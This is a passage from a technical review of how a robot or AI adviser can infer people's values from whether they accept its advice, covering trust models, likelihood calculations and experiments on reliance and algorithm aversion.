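However, refusals are rare when trust is high. The hurried person refuses 89% of the time at a trust of 0.1 but only 10% of the time at 0.9. At a trust of 0.9, there is a 35% chance that they never refuse over ten sites. In that case, the ten acceptances together favour the wrong value by 2.8 to 1.

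How much an action reveals also depends on the advice. At a trust of 0.9, going in unprotected favours *w* = 0.3 by only 1.1 to 1 if the robot recommended it, but by 37 to 1 if the robot advised against it. Taking protection against advice favours *w* = 0.8 by 132 to 1. A robot that already suspects someone is cautious would therefore learn most by recommending the option it expects them to reject, but this would be a poor way to advise someone entering a building with a gunman inside.

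### When trust depends on the person's values

The factor 1 − *t* cancels only if trust is the same under both hypotheses. In Bhat and colleagues' model of trust, it usually differs because people judge advice by their own reward. After the four sites in the earlier example, the cautious person's trust was 0.56 and the hurried person's was 0.17.

At the fifth site the robot recommends protection again. If the observer works out trust separately for each hypothesis, a refusal has probability 0.44 × 0.0266 = 0.012 for the cautious person and 0.83 × 0.9926 = 0.83 for the hurried one. The ratio is 70, nearly double the 37 that equal trust would give, because the hurried person is also more likely to have stopped listening to the robot. An acceptance favours the cautious person (*w* = 0.8) by 5.7 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 if trust were 0.56 for both. The ratio for an acceptance still cannot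 exceed 1/*t*, but *t* is now the trust of the person who likes the advice less, so the limit is 6.

The published rules do not use this extra evidence. The learning robots that Bhat and Shi describe use the weights learned so far to judge whether advice succeeded, update their estimate of trust accordingly, and then apply that single trust value to every candidate *w* in the belief update. This is simpler than tracking a separate history of trust for each candidate, but an early error in the weights can distort later estimates. If the robot wrongly infers that the hurried person is cautious, it counts advice that turned out badly for them as a success, overestimates their trust, and misinterprets their next acceptance.

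Participants in these studies also rated their trust after every site. These ratings contain information about values, which the update rules don't use. Suppose the robot recommends protection, there is a gunman inside, and the person's reported trust falls. In the trust model, trust can fall here only if *w* is below 0.5, because anyone with a higher weight would count the advice as a success. Real ratings are noisier than that, but including them in the likelihood could provide evidence about *w* even for people who never refuse advice.

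### Separating trust from preference

When the observer doesn't know how much a person trusts the robot, accepted advice may reflect either caution or trust. Suppose the observer thinks trust, *t*, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the person accepts advice to take protection. If the person is cautious, the observer's mean estimate of *t* barely changes from 0.50. If they are hurried, it rises to 0.82, since a hurried person who distrusted the robot would probably have refused. A refusal lowers the mean to 0.18 in both cases. If trust doesn't change after a refusal, the next acceptance favours caution (*w* = 0.8) by 5.3 to 1, compared with 2.0 to 1 without the refusal.

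Repeating the same advice at the same threat level does not settle the matter. An observer who sees someone take protection at 80% of the sites where the robot recommends it could be watching any of these people:

| Trust | *w* | Protection when advised to take it | Protection when advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.1% |

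The last column shows how to tell them apart. If *p* is now the chance that the person takes protection when left alone, the two rates are

$$P(\text{protection} \mid \text{advised to}) = t + (1-t)\,p$$

$$P(\text{protection} \mid \text{advised against}) = (1-t)\,p$$

Subtracting the rate at which someone takes protection when advised against it from the rate when advised to take it gives *t*. Dividing the advised-against rate by 1 − *t* gives *p*. If the rates are 80% when advised to and 20% when advised against, then *t* = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and *p* = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A *p* of 0.5 means the person has no preference between the options, so *w* is 0.59 whatever κ is. For any other *p*, the observer also needs κ to find *w*.

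The estimate can be rough with a realistic amount of data. The human missions had 40 sites. If the robot gave each kind of advice at 20 of them and κ were known to be 1, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.35 to 0.85 for *t* and 0.50 to 0.67 for *w*.

Economists have derived the same formula for a different purpose. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that depend on features such as which option is the default. In their hypothetical example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The 40% who opt in have chosen against the default, and so have the 35% who opt out. If defaults only ever attract people, these two groups are the 75% of customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, and 0.40/0.75 = 53% of them prefer to share their data. The remaining 25% take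 whichever option is the default. This figure corresponds to *t* in the disuse model, although *t* is a probability for one person rather than a share of people.

### What the separation assumes

The calculation requires the stakes to be the same under both kinds of advice, but a competent adviser recommends protection where the threat is higher, so the stakes differ. A person with *w* = 0.59, κ = 1 and no trust in the robot takes protection 64% of the time at *d* = 0.8 and 15% at *d* = 0.4. If the robot recommends protection at the first kind of site and advises against it at the second, the subtraction gives a trust of 0.5 instead of 0. Goldin and Reck avoid the problem by assuming that which default a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as it would be if defaults were assigned at random. For a robot, this means comparing sites with the same threat level, or modelling how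 *p* varies with the threat.

They also assume that the default doesn't affect which option a person prefers. Advice often does, because the adviser may know something the person doesn't. In Bhat and Shi's missions, the robot had information about the threats that the participants lacked. A participant who made their own decisions, but raised their estimate of the threat when the robot recommended protection, would look partly obedient.

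Trust, *t*, must also be the same for advice in favor of protection and advice against it. Switching from one to the other changes how often the advice succeeds, which changes trust. An observer who gives all the advice for protection first and all the advice against it afterwards is therefore comparing responses at two different levels of *t*.

The formula also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. Suppose that 40% of a crowd follow any advice, 10% do the reverse, and the other half decide for themselves, with 80% of those taking protection. Then 80% of the crowd takes protection when advised to, and 50% does when advised against it. The formula gives *t* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.71, although 80% of the people who decide for themselves choose protection. Goldin and Reck prove that contrary people always pull the answer towards one half, because the formula counts them equally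 on both sides.

A harder problem is that people who follow advice may want different things from people who don't. Without an assumption about whether they do, Goldin and Reck can only say that between 40% and 65% of all the customers prefer to share their data. If some customers may also be contrary, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. In their study of pension enrolment, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

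The same thing can happen at the door. In one of Goldin and Reck's models, people think for themselves only when the stakes exceed the effort of thinking. If that effort is equivalent to losing 4 units of reward, the hurried person decides alone at *d* = 0.7, since the better option is worth 4.9 more to them. For the cautious person the difference is only 3.6, so they adopt whatever the robot recommends. Because they would never refuse at this threat level, varying the robot's advice would yield a trust estimate of 1 and leave *p* undefined, however much they care about their health.

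People also choose their advisers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study in which participants compared advice from three AI advisers and then picked advisers for new tasks. They came to prefer advisers whose recommendations had matched their own values, and they declined AI help more often when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise. If people keep the advisers they agree with, an observer cannot assume that high trust in an adviser is independent of agreement over values.

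*Time is Knowledge* (2024) tests the Goldin–Reck formula on an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. The share who would stay unvaccinated was 34.2% when having no appointment was the default, 30.3% when having one was the default, and 33.5% with no default. The formula predicts 31.5% with no default, and it misidentifies which default is better for most of the people whom defaults sway. A simple average of the shares under the two defaults, 32.3%, is closer to the observed 33.5%.

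The paper's own method, which uses response times, gives 33.8%. It assumes that someone who is indifferent accepts the default equally fast whichever option it is. But with around 200 people in each group, chance alone could move each share by several points, which is more than the error in any of these predictions. When the researchers resampled the data, their method was the most accurate in 57% of samples and the formula in 23%. The default's effect was also small, so this was an easy test for a method meant for large effects.

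### Measuring reliance without varying the advice

If the robot asks for the person's decision before giving its own, it can observe *p* directly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in a similar setting, where the person makes a prediction about each case and then consults the AI. At the door, the person's first answer would be evidence about *w* at full strength, 132 to 1 or 37 to 1, and whether they then switched would be evidence about *t*. But people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to change their minds than people who hear the advice first.

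A control group can serve the same purpose. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines data sets of both kinds. Where people gave an initial answer, it counts acceptances only among those who first disagreed with the AI. Where they did not, it compares people who received advice with others who had none, and divides the change by the largest change possible. In the running symbols this is

$$\frac{P(\text{protection} \mid \text{advised to}) - p}{1-p} = t$$

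If 80% of people take protection when advised to and 50% do when left alone, the acceptance rate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, as before. When advice makes people less likely to do what it recommends, the paper sets the acceptance rate to zero. That is reasonable for a measure of acceptance, but it doesn't distinguish these people from those who ignore the AI.

Numerical forecasts reveal more than yes-or-no choices, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared forecasts before and after advice and found that people put a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI and 0.55 on either a personal AI or a human expert. When people saw both AIs' recommendations, they kept a weight of 0.35 on their own forecast. These weights are not quite the same as *t*. Someone who always moves 65% of the way to the advice would have the same average weight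 as someone who adopts it outright 65% of the time, but only the second person fits the disuse model. The estimates also depend on the method. They were 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert when calculated as a ratio for each forecast, leaving out cases where the advice was close to the original forecast.

Asking people how much they trust an adviser is easier but much less accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's stated reliance on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with its advice. The paper also reports that the correlation was positive overall but negative within the separate explanation conditions, which is hard to reconcile. Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance, because it includes people who would have made the same choice without the advice.

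Reliance also depends on things other than trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI if they had favourable attitudes to AI or if the correction took extra effort. An observer who needs the probability of adoption should therefore include in *t* the effort of correcting, which a trust questionnaire would not measure.

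### Advice as a bonus

The 1/*t* limit comes from the assumption that people sometimes adopt advice without considering it. Economists often make a different assumption. For example, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, assume that a recommendation can make an option seem better than it otherwise would. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, include a similar effect in a model of what people watch on Netflix. They separate this effect from people's underlying tastes by using idiosyncratic variation in the algorithm's recommendations, which is a form of varied advice on a very large scale.

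Suppose a recommendation adds a fixed bonus *B* to the expected reward of the advised option, and the person then follows the noisy choice rule with κ = 1. If the person takes protection 80% of the time when advised to and 20% when advised against it, *B* is log 4, or 1.39, and *w* is 0.59. The disuse model fits the two rates equally well with a trust of 0.6, and it gives the same *w*.

The same choice can be much stronger evidence under one model than the other. With *t* = 0.6, accepting advice to take protection favours *w* = 0.8 over *w* = 0.3 by 1.6 to 1. With the bonus, the ratio is 34 to 1, because a bonus of 1.39 is far too small to offset the 4.9 that a hurried person would lose by accepting. Refusing the advice favours *w* = 0.3 by 37 to 1 with *t* = 0.6 and by 143 to 1 with the bonus.

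Seeing how people respond to plainly bad advice would help show which model is right. In the disuse model, people adopt such advice at least a fraction *t* of the time, however bad it is, whereas in the bonus model, acceptance falls towards zero as the loss from following it grows. The experiment with the plastic bottles and the wine glass suggests that how much people rely on advice depends on the stakes, which is evidence against a single constant *t*. A careful observer could calculate the likelihood under each model and treat an acceptance as strong evidence only if both agree.

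### Reading obedience as endorsement

The simplest mistake is to leave trust out of the model and treat every choice as the person's own. Consider a hurried person with a trust of 0.6 whom the robot always advises to take protection at *d* = 0.7. They take it with probability

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.0074 = 0.603$$

An observer who uses only the noisy choice rule looks for the weight that would produce this rate of 60.3%. The log-odds are log(0.603/0.397) = 0.42, so 17*w* − 10 = 0.42 and *w* = 0.61. The true value is 0.3. More data would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't fix the error, which comes from how the observer converts the rate into a weight.

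With just the two hypotheses, the mistake also makes the observer falsely confident. The observer treats each acceptance as evidence of 132 to 1 for *w* = 0.8 and each refusal as evidence of 37 to 1 for *w* = 0.3. Over this person's choices, the odds on the wrong value grow by a factor of about 4.5 per site (a geometric mean). If the observer assumed the correct trust, they would shrink by a factor of about 3.1.

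People can also seem to judge advice better when they are only following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting an AI's advice, some of which added explanations or showed separate advice for each type of input. People followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in 61.8% of cases with the plainest version and 66.9% with the fullest. The share rose because people followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

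### Reading contrariness as preference

Under reverse psychology, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is no evidence for or against *w* = 0.3. An observer who assumes disuse would treat the same refusal as evidence of 37 to 1 in favour of *w* = 0.3.

The disuse model can misjudge a contrary person's values even when the robot knows how much they trust it. Suppose the robot knows that *t* = 0.3 and always recommends protection. The person takes protection 30% of the time. In the disuse model, trust alone accounts for that 30%, so the probability that they would choose protection by their own preference is *p* = 0, and the best-fitting weight on health is *w* = 0. If the robot always advised against protection, the same person would take it 70% of the time. The model would then give *p* = 0.7/0.7 = 1, and the best fit would be *w* = 1. The robot would conclude that the person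 cares either nothing for their health or only about their health, depending entirely on what it had recommended.

This error shows up when the advice varies, because subtracting the two rates gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and trust can't be negative. If only a few people in a crowd are contrary, the difference stays positive, so the error is much harder to detect.

Some evidence suggests that people learn to treat advice that is usually wrong as a sign that the opposite is true. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw predictions of whether they would like a song, made by systems that were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. According to the paper's learning model, people exposed to the least accurate system came to expect more from songs it predicted they would dislike. This evidence is limited because a model that learns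 from outcomes will reverse the cues whenever they are usually wrong, whether or not people do. Even if people do reverse them, that is a sensible way to use a reliably wrong adviser rather than defiance of one they distrust, and their choices would still depend on what they wanted.

### Using the wrong level of trust

An observer may have the right model and put the wrong number in it. Take the hurried person with a trust of 0.6 again, always advised to take protection. With unlimited data, the best-fitting weight depends on the trust that the observer assumes:

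| Assumed trust | Fitted *w* (true value 0.3) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 0 |

Assuming too little trust moves the fitted values towards whatever the robot recommended, and assuming too much moves them away from it. The fitted values are most sensitive when the assumed trust is close to the true level, where a difference of 0.05 moves *w* by 0.17 in one direction and 0.30 in the other. The hurried person almost never takes protection by choice, so nearly all of their acceptances come from trust, and the observer has to estimate *p* from the remaining 0.3 percentage points.

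This standard is hard for any measure of trust to meet. Forecasters put a weight of 0.65 on the company's AI, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.79. If *t* were that uncertain here, the fitted *w* could be anything from 0 to 0.54.

The observer makes the opposite error with a cautious person. Suppose the person's trust is only 0.1, but the observer assumes 0.9. The person accepts advice to take protection 97.6% of the time, nearly always because they want it. The observer credits most of this to trust and fits *w* at 0.66 instead of 0.8. Between the two hypotheses, each acceptance favours the right value by 1.1 to 1 when it should favour it by 9.2 to 1, while each of the rare refusals still counts 37 to 1 against it. The evidence still favours the right value on average, but by only about 1.3% per site, so the observer learns almost nothing.

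### How an adviser can confirm its own advice

Bhat and colleagues' adaptive robot adopts the weights it has learned and bases its next recommendations on them. If its likelihood leaves out trust, the robot can mistake advice that a person followed out of trust for evidence of that person's values, so the weights it learns may partly reflect its own earlier recommendations.

Suppose such a robot starts with a uniform belief about *w*, whose mean is 0.5. At *d* = 0.7, protection is worth taking only if *w* is above 0.59, so the robot recommends going in unprotected. The person is cautious, with *w* = 0.8 and a trust of 0.6. They take protection 0.4 × 0.973 = 39% of the time, and the robot fits *w* at 0.56, which is still too low for it to recommend protection. The hurried person has the reverse problem if the robot starts by recommending protection. Their fitted weight of 0.61 is just high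 enough for the robot to keep recommending it.

Whenever trust *t* is above 0.5, the person accepts the advice more than half the time regardless of their values. A robot that ignores trust then infers that they prefer the advised option, adopts that preference, and repeats the advice. The published update rules avoid this loop by including trust, provided the estimate of trust is good enough. In both examples, the loop continues only if the robot assumes that trust is below about 0.2.

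Falling trust can also break the loop, because people start to refuse advice that keeps turning out badly, and their refusals can then correct the estimate. But at *d* = 0.3, advice to go in unprotected usually turns out well, so the cautious person's trust settles at 0.54, which is high enough for the loop to continue. A robot that ignored trust would estimate *w* at about 0.7, below the 0.77 threshold for recommending protection at this threat level.

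Recommender systems also give advice that people can accept or refuse. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates users who sometimes take a recommended item and sometimes choose for themselves among the items they know about. The system repeatedly retrains on the results.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows something similar with human participants. In an experiment, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. They adopted the suggestions so readily that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. The researchers then used those labels to grade the model. For some labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher than when they used labels from people who had seen no suggestions. Annotators were more confident with the suggestions, but no faster. Anyone who treated their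 acceptance of the suggestions as an independent check would have overestimated how well the model matched human judgement.

Occasional random advice would let the robot at the door correctly infer both the hurried person's trust and *p*. The person takes protection 60.3% of the time when advised to and 0.3% when advised against, which gives a trust of 0.6 and a *p* of 0.0074. With real gunmen, random advice would mean sometimes recommending the more dangerous option to people who follow it. Asking people what they would do before advising them yields much of the same information at less risk.

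## Experiments on trust, reliance and learned values

The bounded rationality disuse model makes testable predictions about people. Its inventors have used it in missions with volunteers, mainly to test whether a robot that learns people's weights earns more trust. Other groups have measured how reliance changes with trust, without trying to learn people's values.

### A robot that adopts a person's weights

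Bhat and colleagues first tested two robots with simulated people. One started from a uniform belief about *w*, updated it after every choice and based its advice on the current mean. The other kept *w* fixed at 0.5. People with weights below 0.5 trusted both robots about equally. People with higher weights lost trust in the fixed robot, especially when threats were common, but kept trusting the adaptive one at every threat level.

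The losses explain this pattern. For a robot with *w* = 0.5, the loss is 5 with protection and 5*d* on average without it, so the robot never recommends protection, however likely the threat. That advice suits the hurried person (*w* = 0.3), but the cautious person (*w* = 0.8) loses 8 by following it whenever there is a gunman inside. The simulated people were built to follow the disuse model, so these results show what the model implies and don't test whether it describes real people.

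Bhat, Shi and colleagues then ran the missions with 54 students, who played them as a video game. Before each of 40 sites, a participant saw the drone's estimate of the threat, the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and a recommendation. After each site they rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider. Everyone completed three missions, each with a different adviser, in a balanced order:

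- The non-learner assumed that the person had the same weights as itself.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to judge whether its advice had succeeded and to predict responses, but gave advice based on its own weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and based its advice on them.

Learning started from a uniform prior for 24 of the students and from an informed prior for the other 30. The researchers had made the informed prior by running the learning algorithm on data from an earlier experiment and averaging the results. This prior leaned towards saving health.

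| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform prior (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intended reliance (7-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| **Informed prior (30 people)** | | | |
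| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intended reliance (7-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

With the uniform prior, people trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either of the other advisers and agreed with it more often. They also reported less frustration and thought they were performing better. Their actual performance, which combined the health and time they had left, did not differ significantly between advisers.

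With the informed prior, almost all the differences disappeared, except that people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. The researchers suggest that the learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. The difference could also be due to chance, because they compared the advisers on seven measures. If the measures were independent and the advisers were equivalent, at least one comparison would be significant at the 5% level about 30% of the time.

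The evidence comes from fewer people than one might expect from the number of publications. The book chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports on the same 24 people again. A 2023 paper by Bhat and colleagues, based on data collected before the study was complete, found a similar pattern in 12 engineering students, some or all of whom may be among the 24. The missions described in the chapter had threats at 23 of the 40 sites, which the researchers count as high risk. They ran no low-risk missions for comparison, so their finding that shared values matter less for trust when threats are rare comes only from simulation.

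### What the trust ratings leave open

The chapter concludes that the adaptive learner was able to learn people's values. Higher trust is weak evidence for this, because very different estimates of *w* can lead to the same advice. In the simulations, the drone's estimates of the threat cluster near 0.1 and 0.9. With the costs of the running example, protection is worth taking at 0.9 if *w* is above 0.53, and at 0.1 only if *w* is above 0.91. A robot that estimates *w* as 0.55 when the person's true value is 0.9 therefore still gives the right advice at both threat levels, if it considers only the current site.

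The robot may not have needed to learn anything about individuals either. In the 2023 paper the advisers that did not adapt took their weights from the uniform distribution, whose mean is 0.5, while most participants probably cared more about health. A robot that raised its estimate to 0.75 for everybody would have removed most of the mismatch. The informed-prior experiment points the same way, since a fixed adviser with weights typical of the student population earned an average trust of 0.73, at least as high as the 0.65 for the adviser that had to learn from scratch. (These were different groups of people, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

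A more direct check would compare the learned weights with what participants said they valued. Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. The researchers used these answers to score team performance, but neither they nor the two related papers report the comparison. The slider would be an imperfect standard, because *w* depends on the units of health and time, which people may not have had in mind. But if the people who said they cared most about health also had the highest learned weights, that would be some evidence that the method works.

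The three papers also don't report whether the disuse model predicts choices better than alternatives such as the noisy choice rule without trust. A fair comparison would fit both models to some of a person's choices and test which better predicts the rest.

The trust ratings may not be the model's *t*. The chapter suggests that performance was so similar because participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and so chose in much the same way whichever adviser they had. This is hard to reconcile with the model if *t* equals the rating. At *d* = 0.7 and κ = 1, the cautious person with a trust of 0.42 in an adviser that recommends going in unprotected would take protection 0.58 × 0.973 = 56% of the time. With a trust of 0.65 in an adviser that recommends protection, they would take it 99% of the time. If people did choose alike with every adviser, they adopted advice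 much less often than their ratings imply.

Counts of agreements are not enough to tell whether people relied on the advice or already wanted the recommended option. People agreed with the non-learner at 70% of sites. The model produces that figure if *t* is 0.42 and people left alone would choose the recommended option 49% of the time. A model in which people ignore the advice and want the recommended option at 70% of sites produces the same figure.

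### Whether people rely less when they trust less

Two experiments have estimated reliance separately for high and low trust. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) analysed data from 33 college students who supervised a simulated robot as it picked objects off grocery shelves. They could let the robot work or interrupt it and steer its arm themselves. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 16 people, recruited online, who played a hospital worker and could either send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it by hand.

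Both studies used a hidden Markov model. It assumes that each person is in an unobserved state, here either high or low trust, which can change after every trial and affects what they do. The researchers found the probabilities of changing state, and of relying on the robot in each state, that best explained the observed sequences of choices. These are the estimated probabilities of leaving the task to the robot:

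| Task | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf, clear path | 100% | 97% |
| Shelf, obstacles | 94% | 43% |
| Delivery to one room | 100% | 51% |
| Delivery to several rooms | 91% | 46% |

Reliance falls as trust falls in every row, but hardly at all on the easy shelf task. If leaving the task to the robot counts as accepting its advice, the disuse model gives the probability of refusing as (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*), where *p* now varies with the task. Losing trust should therefore multiply the refusal rate by the same factor for every task.

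On the hard shelf task, refusals rise from 6% to 57% as trust falls, a factor of 9.5. Dividing the 3% refusal rate on the easy task by 9.5 gives a predicted rate of 0.3% for people with high trust, close to the estimate of zero. For deliveries to several rooms, the factor is 6, which gives a predicted rate of 8% for people with high trust on single-room deliveries. The estimate is again zero, so the fit is worse, though with 16 people the difference may not mean much.

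The disuse model therefore passes a rough test, but so does a model in which trust adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of relying on the robot, much as a recommendation adds a fixed bonus in the economists' models. This bonus model predicts refusal rates of 0.15% and 7.5%, almost the same as the disuse model's. These experiments cannot distinguish the two models, even though one acceptance can be far stronger evidence about *w* under the bonus model.

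Using these estimates is also somewhat circular, because the model inferred people's trust from the same choices that the trust is supposed to explain. Both teams checked the inferred trust against people's own ratings, and the two rose together. In the shelf study nobody rated their trust below 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, so "low trust" there may mean only less trust than usual.

Chen and colleagues used a model of trust, fitted to data from 222 people, to change how often people stopped a robot clearing a table. They compared two versions of the robot, neither of which ever dropped anything. The first went straight for the wine glass, which was worth the most points. The second planned with the trust model, so it moved the plastic bottles first and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stopped the second version 54% less often when it reached for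 a can of fish and 31% less often when it reached for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants never stopped the second version at the can and stopped it 71% less often at the glass.

People rely more on a robot after watching it succeed at a safe task. In Chen and colleagues' model, trust changes how likely people think the robot is to succeed, and they then weigh the risk, so this finding does not favour disuse over other accounts. The trust model's slightly better fit is weak evidence, because Akaike's information criterion, a standard correction for extra parameters, would cancel the gain.

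### Relying too much and too little

The researchers set the payoffs in these experiments, so one can calculate whether relying on the robot was worthwhile. On the hard shelf task, the robot succeeded 75% of the time. Letting it work earned 3 points if it succeeded and lost 4 if it failed, an average gain of 1.25 points, while interrupting earned nothing. People with low trust interrupted 57% of the time and earned less as a result, which is what human-factors researchers call disuse.

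The delivery robot also succeeded 75% of the time, but the payoffs favoured the opposite choice. Sending it earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, an average gain of 12.5 points, while delivering by hand always earned 30. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to be worth using. People with high trust still sent it at least 91% of the time, although they were told to get the highest score they could.

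An observer trying to infer what these people valued could explain their behaviour in three ways. They may have disliked steering the robot by hand so much that avoiding it was worth more than 17.5 points to them. They may have valued only the points and overestimated the robot. Or, as the disuse model supposes, they may have stopped weighing up the options and sent the robot because they trusted it. The observer cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. Asking people to estimate the robot's success rate would help, because someone who puts it at 75% and still sends the robot has not overestimated it.

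### After the adviser fails

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. The two studies by Mangalindan and colleagues show that a single failure can matter a great deal, depending on the circumstances.

In the shelf study, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a failure moved people from high to low trust 71% of the time on an easy task and 33% of the time on a hard one. They estimated that success on a hard task moved people from low to high trust 64% of the time, while success on an easy task never did. The 64% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 27 percentage points. The Beta model of trust uses fixed increments and does not account for task difficulty, so an observer who used it here would overestimate how much trust a run of easy successes had restored.

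The robot could also ask the person for help. When it did so on a hard task, people with low trust moved to high trust an estimated 13% of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking can help to repair trust, but the estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. In a second experiment with 18 people, a robot that asked for help on hard tasks unless trust was probably high earned a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. The trust model may have contributed little to this gain, because the robots differed in whether they asked for help at all as well as in whether they tracked trust.

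In the delivery study, Mangalindan and colleagues varied what the robot told people after a failure:

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial preserved trust best, although the researchers advise against using it when the robot is at fault. The study had so few participants that the ranking of the messages could well change in a larger one. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so participants who lost trust were carrying over a bad experience from one robot to the next.

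If messages affect trust, they also affect what an observer should infer from the next choice. Someone who keeps accepting advice after a failure may like the advice, or may believe the excuse given for the failure. An observer who estimates that person's trust only from successes and failures will miss the second possibility.

The participants in these experiments had no human adviser to compare with, so the results don't show that people judge machines more harshly than human advisers. In the forecasting study in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave advice from a personal AI and from a human expert the same average weight. That is evidence against a general aversion to machine advice, but because the weights are averages, they don't show how people respond to a mistake.

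### Predicting when people accept advice

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested several models of human reliance on AI with participants whose choices had not been used to fit the models. They asked 245 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 20 profiles with the help of an AI system that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer after each one. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 points for some participants and 20 for others.

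Their hidden Markov model, with three levels of trust, predicted individual decisions better than any of its rivals. One rival treated acceptance as a calculation of costs and benefits. In it, people estimate the probability *c* that the AI is right from its recent record, and then follow the noisy choice rule. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ times the reward for a correct one, and people do not distort probabilities, the advantage of accepting is

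$$(1+\lambda)(2c-1)$$

At *c* = 0.75, this is 0.75 for the low penalty and 1.5 for the high one. With a κ of 1, people would accept 68% of the time under the low penalty and 82% under the high one. A higher penalty, like a higher κ, makes them more decisive but never changes which answer is better.

The poor performance of this rival is limited evidence about how people decide, because the cost-benefit calculation ignores the profile. It assigns the same probability of accepting to someone who sees a description of a surgeon and a prediction of low income as to someone who sees a far more believable prediction. The hidden Markov model could use the profile, the participant's background and the result of the previous task. Three general-purpose prediction methods with the same information also did worse than the hidden Markov model, so the hidden state did improve the predictions. But the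 comparison did not include a model in which people sometimes adopt the advice and otherwise judge the profile for themselves, as the disuse model would suggest.

One fitted effect conflicts with the usual picture of trust. In the Beta model, for example, correct advice always raises trust and wrong advice always lowers it. But among people at the lowest trust level, those who had just accepted correct advice were 19 percentage points less likely to move up than those who had just accepted wrong advice. This result may be an artefact, because Li and colleagues let feedback affect the next decision both directly and through trust, and the fitting procedure can divide the effect between the two in odd ways. The result is still a reason to be careful about interpreting the hidden state as trust, even when it predicts well.

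### Advice that changes what people like

All these models assume that advice affects people's choices but not their values. The music experiment in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* gives some reason to doubt this. Its 30 participants had already said which songs they liked or disliked. After seeing the system's prediction and listening to a song, they rated the song from 1 to 9.

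When the system predicted that participants would dislike a song they liked, they rated it 0.78 points lower than when it predicted correctly. A prediction that they would like a song they disliked raised its rating by 0.55 points. Participants trusted the more accurate systems more, and did so within the first ten songs. It is less clear whether trust strengthened the effect on ratings. An initial analysis showed no sign of this. A second analysis compared each song's rating with its rating under a system that was right half the time. It showed that predictions of dislike lowered ratings by 0.26 points more when they came from the most accurate system than when they came from the least accurate one. Predictions of liking showed no such difference.

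The predictions may have changed how much people enjoyed the songs, or only the ratings they reported. Either way, a system that learned tastes from ratings given after its predictions would partly be learning its own predictions. Including the probability of adopting advice in the likelihood would not correct this, because nobody in the experiment was choosing whether to follow advice. The system would need ratings from before the prediction, which this experiment included.

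## How far a wrong model moves the inferred values

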